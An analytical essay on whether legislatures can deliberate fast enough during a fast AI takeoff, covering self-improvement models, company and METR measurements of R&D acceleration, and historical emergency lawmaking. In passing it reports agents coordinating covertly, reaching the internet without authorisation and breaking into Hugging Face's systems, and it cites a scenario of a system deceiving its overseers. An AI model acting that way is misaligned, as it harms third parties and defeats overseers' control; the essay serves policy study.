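# Can democratic deliberation keep pace with decisions during a fast AI takeoff?

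## What is the worry about democracy and a fast AI takeoff?

A fast AI takeoff is a period of months or less in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. No one has seen one. The idea has moved from speculation towards policy because AI companies now use their own systems for much of the research that produces the next systems, so each generation of systems could speed up work on the next. Democracies usually settle large public questions through legislatures, which take months or years. During a fast takeoff, governments might have to settle equally large questions in weeks, and the worry is that a few officials would settle them alone.

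For example, a government might have days to decide whether a leading AI project may continue its work. The government has learned that the project has automated its own research: AI systems propose the experiments, run them and build their successors, while the human staff struggle to follow. Some tests suggest that the newest system deceives its overseers, but the results are ambiguous, and a foreign competitor is close behind.

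In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional month-by-month forecast, worried researchers tell a joint committee of company leaders and government employees that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that the system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the Chinese project is two months behind. The scenario is openly guesswork, but it is a fair illustration of how little evidence decision-makers might have.

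A fast takeoff could result from an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Better systems enlarge the automated research workforce, which then builds even better systems. Software improvements can go back into the research almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years. The explosion could still fizzle before it carried AI far past human ability.

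Deliberation here means informed public argument among representatives or citizens before a binding decision. A careful meeting in the White House does not count, because the public has no part in it. Accountability means that decision-makers must explain themselves to someone who can correct, punish or remove them, and it can come after the decision. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) takes three components of accountability (transparency, answerability and sanction) from the political scientist Mark Bovens and finds all three in how democracies oversee central banks. The bank publishes its minutes, its officials testify to the legislature, and politicians control appointments. This arrangement works only while the overseers can judge the bank's performance for themselves.

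### The choices at stake, and what deliberation adds to them

A critical AI choice is a decision with large and hard-to-reverse effects. Seven of them recur in writing on the subject:

- Whether to let automated AI research continue, slow it or halt it. If nobody decides, it continues.
- Whether a company may put a new system to work internally. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems in-house first, so outsiders may not notice that anyone has made this choice.
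- Whether to release a system. Nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded it.
- Whether to disclose a danger to the legislature, the public or other countries. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that a president who had already agreed to secrecy would treat a whistleblower as a traitor.
- Whether to take over a company or its computers. In *AI 2027* the White House plans to seize the data centres of trailing firms under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, and to give them to the leader.
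- Whether to bargain with a rival. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a proposal from the AI Futures Project, imagines a president offering China a joint system of AI regulation.
- Whether to use force. The Pentagon in *AI 2027* draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends writing response plans in advance for a similar set of crises, plus the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and an attempt by insiders to seize power. The last of these is a problem for any plan that relies on the insiders' judgement.

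These choices would also come close together. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts hard-to-reverse decisions "in rapid succession". If a legislature missed the decision to continue research, a more capable system would already be running and a rival would be alarmed by the time legislators considered military use.

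Public argument would, most obviously, add information to the decision about the self-automating project. A hearing can call the dissenting researcher, the outside tester and the competitor's engineer, whom the project's managers have little reason to invite. People who had served on the Church Committee, the Senate panel that investigated American intelligence agencies in the 1970s, made this point in a text published by the Brennan Center. They blamed much of the error and abuse they had found on excessive secrecy, which deprived the agencies of input from informed overseers in Congress and the courts.

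Deliberation also forces officials to give public reasons. "The rival is two months behind" may be a sound reason to carry on, or it may be an old estimate that people keep repeating. Officials are more likely to find out if they must defend the claim to opponents. Deliberation gives the people who would bear the risk of a mistake some part, through their representatives, in accepting that risk. The same Church Committee veterans counted the resulting public support among the strengths that governments lose through secrecy. Finally, debate before a decision lets those who disagree propose an amendment, go to court or withhold money while they can still affect the outcome.

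Some of the evidence for these benefits is weaker than it looks. Forethought imagines the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. It quotes Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, who believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different course, "filled with far more risks". This is good evidence for the value of having time to think, but the Kennedys deliberated in secret with advisers, so it is little evidence for the value of public debate. Enow, a student of public policy, gives a more relevant example in *The 30-Day problem*, arguing that long deliberation over the European Union's AI Act produced rules on bias and transparency that China's rapid deployment lacks. But Enow compares the text of a law with a practice, and does not show that the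 law has made Europeans safer.

### Who can act in the United States

Congress has the widest formal powers. As The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* recounts, Article I of the Constitution lets it organise and fund the executive branch, confirm senior officials, declare war, conduct investigations and make law. A law needs both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each to override a veto. Congress's everyday tool is oversight, which the Congressional Research Service's *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function* describes as reviewing, monitoring and supervising how the executive carries out policy. According to the same report, many members find this work tedious and thankless and give it little attention.

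The president commands the armed forces, directs the agencies, negotiates with other states and can invoke emergency statutes. The president uses the National Security Council to make decisions that involve several departments. The council's staff work in the White House, prepare the options and answer to the president. The national security adviser, who leads the staff, does not need Senate confirmation.

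The defence and intelligence services have the secrets and the means of force. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, has evaluated models before release through partnerships with developers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) asked Congress to give the centre permanent legal authority and to make its evaluations compulsory for the most capable models. Even under that proposal, the centre could recommend changes but not block a release.

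Courts can stop unlawful action, but only after someone brings a case. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, warn that a government using AI systems might complete an unlawful action before a judge could issue an order, leaving injured citizens to seek remedies afterwards. AI companies own their systems and are usually the first to learn what a new model can do. They also decide what happens to it unless a law or an official intervenes.

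Secrecy limits how many members of Congress can take part in deliberation. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes three levels of access to classified material: the general membership, the intelligence committees, and the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two committees. The executive branch often decides alone which of them to tell. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains that for covert action, the law lets a president who cites extraordinary circumstances report only to the Gang of Eight, and extend the restriction after 180 days by notifying the same eight people that the circumstances persist. Those rules would cover secret sabotage of a foreign AI project, but they would not by themselves justify hiding a domestic company's research from Congress.

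### The argument in four steps

The worry can now take the form of an argument:

1. A fast takeoff compresses several critical AI choices into weeks.
2. Legislatures and the public cannot inform themselves and decide in that time.
3. The people who can act in that time are a few executive officials and security staff.
4. Democratic bodies therefore keep their formal powers but lose their effect on the outcome.

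Each claim could be false while the others are true, and different evidence would count against each.

The claim about compression rests first on a technical forecast. Chan and colleagues conclude that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, but they also list what could prevent such an explosion: research that yields less as the easy ideas run out, too little computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more. The think tank IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far that automation would accelerate AI. Data showing that automated research had slowed down after an early burst would therefore undercut the argument. The argument also assumes that the government would lose a lot by waiting, since otherwise it would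 not face a deadline of days. If it could halt the project with little loss, and knew that its rival had halted too, it could stop the work and let Congress take its time. The time pressure therefore comes as much from a default of carrying on and fear of the competitor as from the speed of the machines.

The claim about legislatures covers both learning and voting. Voting can be quick, but two things make learning harder. OpenAI's assessment is that policymakers have limited visibility into how far AI is already accelerating its own development, and War on the Rocks reports that often fewer than ten congressional staff have authority to oversee a given intelligence issue. If a legislature followed the research for months and then rewrote an emergency bill in a few days with a clear grasp of its contents, that would be strong evidence against this part of the argument. A fast vote on a text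 that party leaders had drafted overnight would not be, because legislators would not have deliberated on it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI tools could help Congress negotiate and draft legislation rapidly, but they leave the question open.

The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, gives three reasons why the decision would then fall to a few executive officials: presidents can finish acting before Congress reacts, classification hides the details, and judges tend to defer when the government invokes security. The claim would be wrong if other people held a real veto. In *AI 2027*, for example, the White House considers replacing the head of the leading company but backs off after its employees protest. The claim would also be wrong if the company made the choice and the government heard about it later. Public control would be just as weak in that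 case, but a remedy aimed at the president would not constrain the person who decided.

The conclusion that formal powers lose their effect is the hardest part of the argument to test. Rozenshtein illustrates it with an imagined cyberattack on the electricity grid. An American military AI system detects the intrusion, selects a counterattack and disables foreign military networks within about three minutes. The president learns of it at breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day from the television news. Congress could still hold hearings and cut funds, but the operation would be over. The president did not make the decision either, so the example goes slightly further than is necessary to support the argument.

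The best test of this argument is whether an objection would have changed the result. An absence of votes in Congress would not be enough to establish the conclusion, because a legislature that stays silent may simply agree. Accountability can also change decisions without a vote, because officials who expect to testify, and perhaps to lose their posts, may choose more cautiously from the start. Evidence of such caution in a real emergency would weaken the argument, as would a case in which a legislature reversed a hasty decision before the harm became permanent.

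### Why it matters to people who trust democracies to lead

Many proposals for advanced AI depend on a democracy leading its development. OpenAI argues that democracies are uniquely placed to develop powerful AI responsibly because they combine innovation with public accountability, independent oversight and the ability to correct course. It also wants democratic processes to set the pace of development. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues for a government-led project under a coalition of democratic countries, because the first project to build artificial general intelligence might end up with something close to world government.

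If the four-step argument holds, these proposals rely on protections that may not work when the project most needs them. A country can have free elections and an independent legislature and still leave the decision about the self-automating project to six people in a closed room. While they decide, the public depends on their character and their fear of later consequences. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises a related problem about a single project tied closely to the US government. Its designers could build in checks and balances, but these would be policy choices, and so easier to remove than the pressure that competing projects put on one another. The note concludes that centralising is probably a net harm, but describes this conclusion as very uncertain.

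Even so, a democracy leading in AI would differ from an authoritarian state doing so. Enow rejects "speed or democracy" as a false choice and suggests that legislatures set broad limits within which expert bodies can act quickly, subject to audit. Democracies also have checks that don't require new legislation. *AI 2027* describes a whistleblower leaking a memo to the *New York Times* and Congress sending subpoenas to officials and executives. By then, though, the AI system is already doing a year's worth of research every week. A leak protects the public only if it comes early enough, which nobody can guarantee. Anyone who wants a democracy to lead therefore needs to ask what its officials could do in those few weeks, whom they would have to tell, and who could stop them.

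## How does the speed of AI progress compare with the speed of legislatures?

How many weeks officials would have depends on how quickly automated research speeds up. How long a legislature needs is easier to establish, because legislatures have responded to emergencies before and left dated records. Estimates of the research speedup still rest mostly on models, along with a few measurements from inside AI companies.

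### How automated research could accelerate itself

Once AI systems can do all of the research that produces their successors, a company could run the equivalent of an enormous research staff on the computers it already owns. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, since it can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write) and a human researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

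Ten thousand times as many researchers would not make discoveries ten thousand times as fast, because they would duplicate one another's work and the easy ideas would run out. The parameter r, the returns to research effort, compares the growth of the workforce with the growing difficulty of the work. Suppose AI software doubles in quality and the automated workforce doubles with it. If the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, r is above 1 and the next doubling arrives sooner. If the two effects cancel out, r equals 1 and progress continues at the same rate. If the larger workforce doesn't make up for the harder problems, r is below 1 and progress slows.

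Chan and colleagues write this as an equation, in which A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. Under full automation, better software adds labour, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It increases over time only if λ is larger than β, which means that r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1.

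The figures for r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose central estimates, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

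Progress reaches ten times its original pace only at the end of those 17 months. Nine doublings at the original pace would take about 40 months, so the average speed over the whole period is about 2.4 times the starting speed. The first four doublings take a year, and the ninth takes about two weeks. The 17 months begin only once AI systems have taken over all of the research, which has not happened at any company.

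The result depends heavily on r. With β still at 1.01, the same calculation gives about two and a half years to reach the tenfold pace if r is 1.2, and about nine months if r is 1.9. But r could easily be below 1.2. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with an acceleration that fades.

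Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly in the years that supplied the data, so the estimates may attribute gains from more chips to better software, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published authors as a stand-in for research labour, which could bias the figure either way. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold at the speed of a fast takeoff.

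### What could hold the loop back

The 17-month figure accounts for diminishing returns but not for other obstacles. Chan and colleagues discuss four possible ones, and the evidence on most of them is limited.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Computing power is much less of an obstacle if small experiments are a good guide to what works at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, but some ideas can only be shown to work at full scale.

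Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have worked around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from quick checks of which ones worked. This method also suits AI research fairly well, but it suits biology less because checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A fast takeoff could therefore be very uneven, with systems far beyond human ability at writing software but not nearly so far ahead at developing drugs.

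Some tasks may be hard to automate. If a tenth of the work stayed at human speed and nothing else could proceed without it, research could speed up at most tenfold, however fast the machines became. Davidson and colleagues (2026) use a model to show that explosive progress is still possible in principle if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. But Chan and colleagues concede that there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would matter.

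The last obstacle is the length of training runs, which may be the hardest to reconcile with the 17-month calculation. By the end of the modelled period, software quality doubles about every two weeks. A company that needed a new three-month training run for each doubling could not come close to that pace. Developers would have to improve existing models without retraining them, or train new ones far more quickly. Both are happening to some extent, but it is unclear how far either can go.

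### What companies and outsiders have measured

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. A more informative figure is the share of research and development work that its systems completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Both figures come from the company itself. Neither measures speed, because a researcher who no longer writes code may still spend the week waiting for an experiment to finish.

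Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. The most thorough outside attempt to get that evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment for the work.

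METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

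This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun, but it has serious limits. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. "Well-specified" tasks are those with clear answers, which most questions that a government has to settle don't have. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take the most important reassurance, or warning, on trust.

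A doubling of pace does not by itself prove that AI is building AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a 90% acceleration in April 2024, when AI systems did far less of the research. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Something similar could explain part of the recent acceleration, and METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the one in late 2025. IFP reports that Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Mowshowitz explains this by saying that the acceleration appears only if one includes models that Anthropic had not released. If so, anyone relying on public information, as most legislators do, would have missed it.

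The step from a doubled pace to a tenfold one depends on how much extra labour each gain requires. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, reasons backwards from the doubling. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so for the overall pace to double, software discoveries must be arriving two to three times as fast. If experiments matter about as much as labour, then labour must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Adjusting for the easy ideas that the faster pace has already used up brings the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

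Other people's conversions differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would double the pace. It was responding to an earlier claim by Anthropic that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain Anthropic had then observed, or about fortyfold. Under Cotra's assumption about experiments, labour would have to rise a hundredfold for software discoveries to arrive ten times as fast, even before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. An automated workforce of millions might supply that much labour. But Cotra's assumption also implies a much smaller λ than the 1.40 used in the 17-month calculation, which leaves out limits on experiments.

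Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in a *Financial Times* interview a few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the company's latest advances and quicker releases to AI's contribution to building its successors (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*).

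The two statements can both be true. AI could have become important to Google DeepMind's work while only keeping progress on its old trend, for instance by making up for ideas becoming harder to find. Still, a committee that heard from both companies in November 2026 would have learned that progress had doubled at one and stayed level at the other, on indexes each company had built for itself. Nobody has measured anything near a tenfold pace. The case for expecting one rests on r and on how fast the automated share of research is rising.

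### Would society feel the effects as quickly?

Faster research need not mean faster change outside the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known version of this objection. It distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and changing how people and organisations work, which is much slower. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and regulators have good reasons to be careful. On this view, legislatures have years to respond, even if research advances quickly.

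Chan and colleagues accept part of the argument. They write that even systems far beyond human ability might not accelerate technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time. Forethought also expects acceleration to be uneven, and smallest in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

But some effects of AI do not depend on society adopting it. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one had bought these agents or reorganised their work around them. Defence can also take longer than attack. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine,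 but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one at a time.

The objection is therefore a good reason to think that legislatures can take their time over rules for AI in hiring, schools or medicine. It applies much less to most of the critical AI choices, such as whether to let automated research continue or whether to use a new system in a cyberattack, because a company or an army can act on those before anyone else has adopted the technology.

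### How quickly legislatures have acted

Legislatures can move very fast. On 9 March 1933, with the banks closed by presidential order, the United States Congress met in special session to consider the Emergency Banking Act. The House of Representatives limited debate to 40 minutes, and most members voted without having seen a copy. The Senate passed the bill by 73 votes to 7, and President Roosevelt signed it the same evening. Among other things, the act retroactively approved his order closing the banks.

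Congress took 13 days to approve the bank rescue of 2008. On 20 September the Treasury sent it a three-page proposal asking for authority to spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets, free from court review. The Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve testified before committees in both chambers the following week. The House rejected a revised bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September. The Senate passed another version on 1 October, the House accepted it on 3 October, and President Bush signed it that day. By then Congress had changed the plan to release the money in instalments, allow some court review, and create a special inspector general and an oversight panel.

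The first months of the Covid-19 pandemic produced two similar cases. In Washington, the Senate majority leader introduced the CARES Act, a relief package worth about $2 trillion, on 19 March 2020. Two procedural votes failed while the parties bargained. The Senate then passed the bill by 96 votes to 0 late on 25 March, a few hours after senators received the final text, which was about 880 pages long. No committee had held a hearing on the package as a whole. The House approved it on 27 March without a recorded vote, although one member had demanded one, and the president signed it the same day.

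The UK government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020. The House of Commons took it through every stage on 23 March, the House of Lords passed it on 25 March, and it became law that evening. It ran to more than 300 pages and gave ministers broad powers over public gatherings, borders and public services. Although the Commons debated the bill for only one day, members still won a requirement for the Commons to vote every six months on keeping the temporary powers.

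Ordinary laws take far longer to pass, even on closely related subjects. The Obama administration proposed reforms to financial regulation in June 2009, after the crisis that had led to the rescue, and the resulting Dodd–Frank Act became law 13 months later. California took about nine months in 2025 to pass SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety practices.

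The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. Members of the European Parliament tabled over 3,000 amendments in committee, and the Parliament settled its position in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than 39 months after the proposal. AI changed while legislators worked on the bill. The Commission's original text had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them partway through.

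### How much AI progress fits inside a law

If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, each day of legislating would see as much progress as ten days do now. The table applies that rate to the time each law took, from first formal proposal or introduction to signature, or to entry into force for the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Time taken | AI progress in that time at a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
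| Emergency Banking Act (US, 1933) | 1 day | 10 days |
| Coronavirus Act (UK, 2020) | 6 days | 60 days |
| CARES Act (US, 2020) | 8 days | 80 days |
| Bank rescue (US, 2008) | 13 days | 130 days |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | about 9 months | over 7 years |
| Dodd–Frank Act (US, 2010) | 13 months | almost 11 years |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | 39 months | over 32 years |

If AI progress were ten times faster than today, emergency laws would struggle to keep up but might manage it. In the 13 days Congress took in 2008, AI would advance as much as it now does in 130 days. That is enough to roughly double the quality of AI software, based on the starting rate that Chan and colleagues use, so systems would be about twice as good when Congress finished as when it started. To limit the change to what now happens in 13 days, Congress would have to finish in about 31 hours. Of the laws in the table, only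 the one from 1933 passed that quickly.

The figure of 32 years is harder to interpret because it assumes that the tenfold pace would hold steady for 39 months, whereas in the model the pace would keep rising until physical limits pushed r below 1. The figure is not a forecast, but it does show that the ordinary legislative process could not respond to anything that happened during a fast takeoff. Even the five weeks or so that Congress usually takes off in August would contain about a year of progress.

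The gap looks much smaller at the speed METR measured, which is twice the earlier pace. At that speed, a law that takes 13 days to pass spans 26 days of progress at the old rate, and one that takes 39 months spans six and a half years. Emergency legislation can easily keep up with that, but ordinary legislation was struggling even before the latest acceleration, as the late additions to the EU's AI Act illustrate.

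When a legislature starts also matters a great deal. Suppose Congress began work on a law that takes 13 months to pass just as AI systems took over all of the research. In the model, progress accelerates slowly at first, so Congress would miss about 20 months' worth of progress at today's pace before the law passed. If it began the same law 17 months later, it would miss almost 11 years' worth, even if the pace stopped rising. Starting early would reduce the amount of progress Congress misses by far more than any plausible reform of its procedures.

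### Voting quickly and deliberating quickly

The emergency laws show that Congress can hold a vote within two weeks, which refutes the simplest version of the claim that legislatures are too slow. Both chambers also passed an authorisation of military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the president signed it four days later. The record is mixed on whether legislators can inform themselves, argue and change the proposal in that time.

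In 1933 there was almost no deliberation, since House members did not know in any detail what they were approving. The CARES Act involved hard bargaining among party leaders, but most members could only accept or reject the outcome. Senators did vote on an amendment to limit unemployment benefits, which failed on a tie. The 2008 rescue is the best case for fast deliberation. Legislators questioned officials in public, defeated a bill and obtained protections that the Treasury had not offered. Even so, the law was broad enough for the Treasury to depart from the plan it had presented to Congress. On 14 October, eleven days after the president signed the law, the Treasury announced that it would use the money to buy shares in banks.

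The official dates also leave out earlier work. Treasury staff had sketched options for a bank rescue in April 2008, and British officials had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic before Covid-19 appeared. Legislators could call on people who had studied bank failures and epidemics for decades, but a fast takeoff would be new to everyone. Forethought points out that technology can speed up while human learning and institutional schedules do not. It compares the result to a world in which progress continues as normal but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

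Gathering the facts could easily take longer than passing the law. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, and METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, 113 days later. If AI progress were ten times faster, a delay of that length would cover about three years of progress at the current pace.

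This company was cooperative and already had an experienced evaluator on site. A congressional committee would start with less access and less expertise, and its members would have to read the findings, hear objections and agree on what to do. Proposals that aim for speed face the same difficulty. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) praises a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give expert agencies six months to publish safety standards for different levels of AI hazard. That is quick for American regulators, but if AI advanced at ten times today's pace, those six months would contain five years' worth of progress, and the standards would be written for systems that the leading companies had long since replaced.

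## Why would a fast takeoff move decisions to a few executive officials?

Even if Congress were too slow for a fast takeoff, the president might not gain power. Company executives might decide instead, or nobody might. The claim that power would move to a few executive officials therefore needs its own explanation. Writers on government have offered several since the eighteenth century, most of them with wars, bank failures or terrorism in mind. The self-automating project, which the government has only days to decide whether to stop, is a useful test of how well their arguments apply to AI.

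### One president and 535 legislators

The oldest explanation is that one person can decide faster than a group, and Congress has 535 voting members. Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed Constitution in *The Federalist 70* (1788), wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" mark the work of one person far more than that of any larger group. He warned that dividing executive power between two equals, or requiring a president to get a council's consent, might obstruct action "in the most critical emergencies of the state".

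Hamilton thought that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement encourages careful thought and restrains the majority. Once a law has passed, debate is over and the executive has to carry it out with energy. The decision about the self-automating project is hard to assign to either branch. Ordering a data centre to shut down is a job for an executive, but deciding whether a country should accept the risk of building machines far more capable than people looks much more like legislation.

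People who quote Hamilton on speed tend to leave out his second reason for wanting one person in charge, which is that the public can see whom to blame. Members of a council can each say the others overruled them, and Hamilton wrote that such councils are "almost always a cloak" to the faults of the leader they advise. He thought a group small enough for one artful member to unite was more dangerous than a single ruler. His essay is therefore a poor defence of a president and a few advisers who share a secret, because they would have the speed he wanted without the public responsibility he expected to come with it.

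In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), the political theorist Scheuerman extends the argument from emergencies to ordinary life. Technology, business and daily routines have sped up, so laws go out of date sooner and governments have to adapt more often. If people believe the executive is the branch that can act quickly, and more situations seem to call for quick action, power gradually shifts towards the executive even when there is no emergency. Presidents also have a reason to exaggerate or invent emergencies, and AI would give them plenty of opportunity. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis, so a president who wanted to claim an emergency could pick an estimate that supported it.

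Scheuerman says that only systematic research could show whether faster change has enlarged executive power. He also ends by doubting his own premise that the executive can act quickly, since the modern executive is a collection of agencies that often compete, and even dictatorships can take a long time to do simple things. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department, recalls President Truman's prediction that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Deliberation has also become faster since 1788, when legislators had to travel for days to meet.

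The executive's advantage over Congress is mostly that the president can end an internal dispute by choosing a side, while no member of Congress can settle one for the other 534. For the self-automating project, the officials who test models might want a halt, the Pentagon might want the new system, and government lawyers might doubt that the president could order either. That argument could easily take two weeks if the president didn't end it.

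### Secrets, old laws and accomplished facts

Congress can't act on something it doesn't know about, and the president's staff would usually find out first. Classification can limit a briefing to eight legislators. Rozenshtein also describes what the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box". Even the designers of an AI system can't fully explain its outputs, and secrecy keeps out other people who might try. Suppose the government classified the deception tests on the self-automating project because they also revealed how well the system could break into computers. A few legislators could read the results, but they couldn't show them to an independent researcher and ask whether the tests were any good.

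A secret would be harder to keep at the start of a takeoff than in most intelligence work, because it would begin inside a private company. Dozens or hundreds of employees might know about the tests before any official did, and some might talk. But officials might know only what the company chose to tell them. A president who relied on the company's chief executive for the facts, and on its staff to interpret them, could end up approving a choice the company had already made, in which case Congress would have lost influence without the president gaining much.

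The president also needs legal authority, and officials in a hurry tend to find it in laws written for other purposes. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (Posner and Vermeule, 2009) gives several examples. President Roosevelt regulated the banks in 1933 under a 1917 law about trading with wartime enemies. In 2008 officials rescued the insurer AIG by in effect buying it, but they structured the purchase as a loan to fit a 1932 statute that allowed loans. After September 2001 the Bush administration pursued al-Qaeda's money partly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Congress had passed in 1977 to restrict the president's power to seize property in a crisis. Presidents also rarely lack declared emergencies. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 in force in 2025.

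These laws would probably help a president who wanted to continue the self-automating project more than one who wanted to stop it. The Defense Production Act is mainly for getting industry to produce things, so officials could use it to get the project more computers. The 1977 act deals with threats that come largely from abroad. Ordering an American company to stop its research at home would require a much broader reading of either law.

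Judges do sometimes reject bold readings of executive authority, as in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. But a company ordered to stop its research would have a strong reason to sue, while it is hard to think of anyone who could sue the government for letting the research continue. Legal challenges would therefore mostly delay the more cautious decision.

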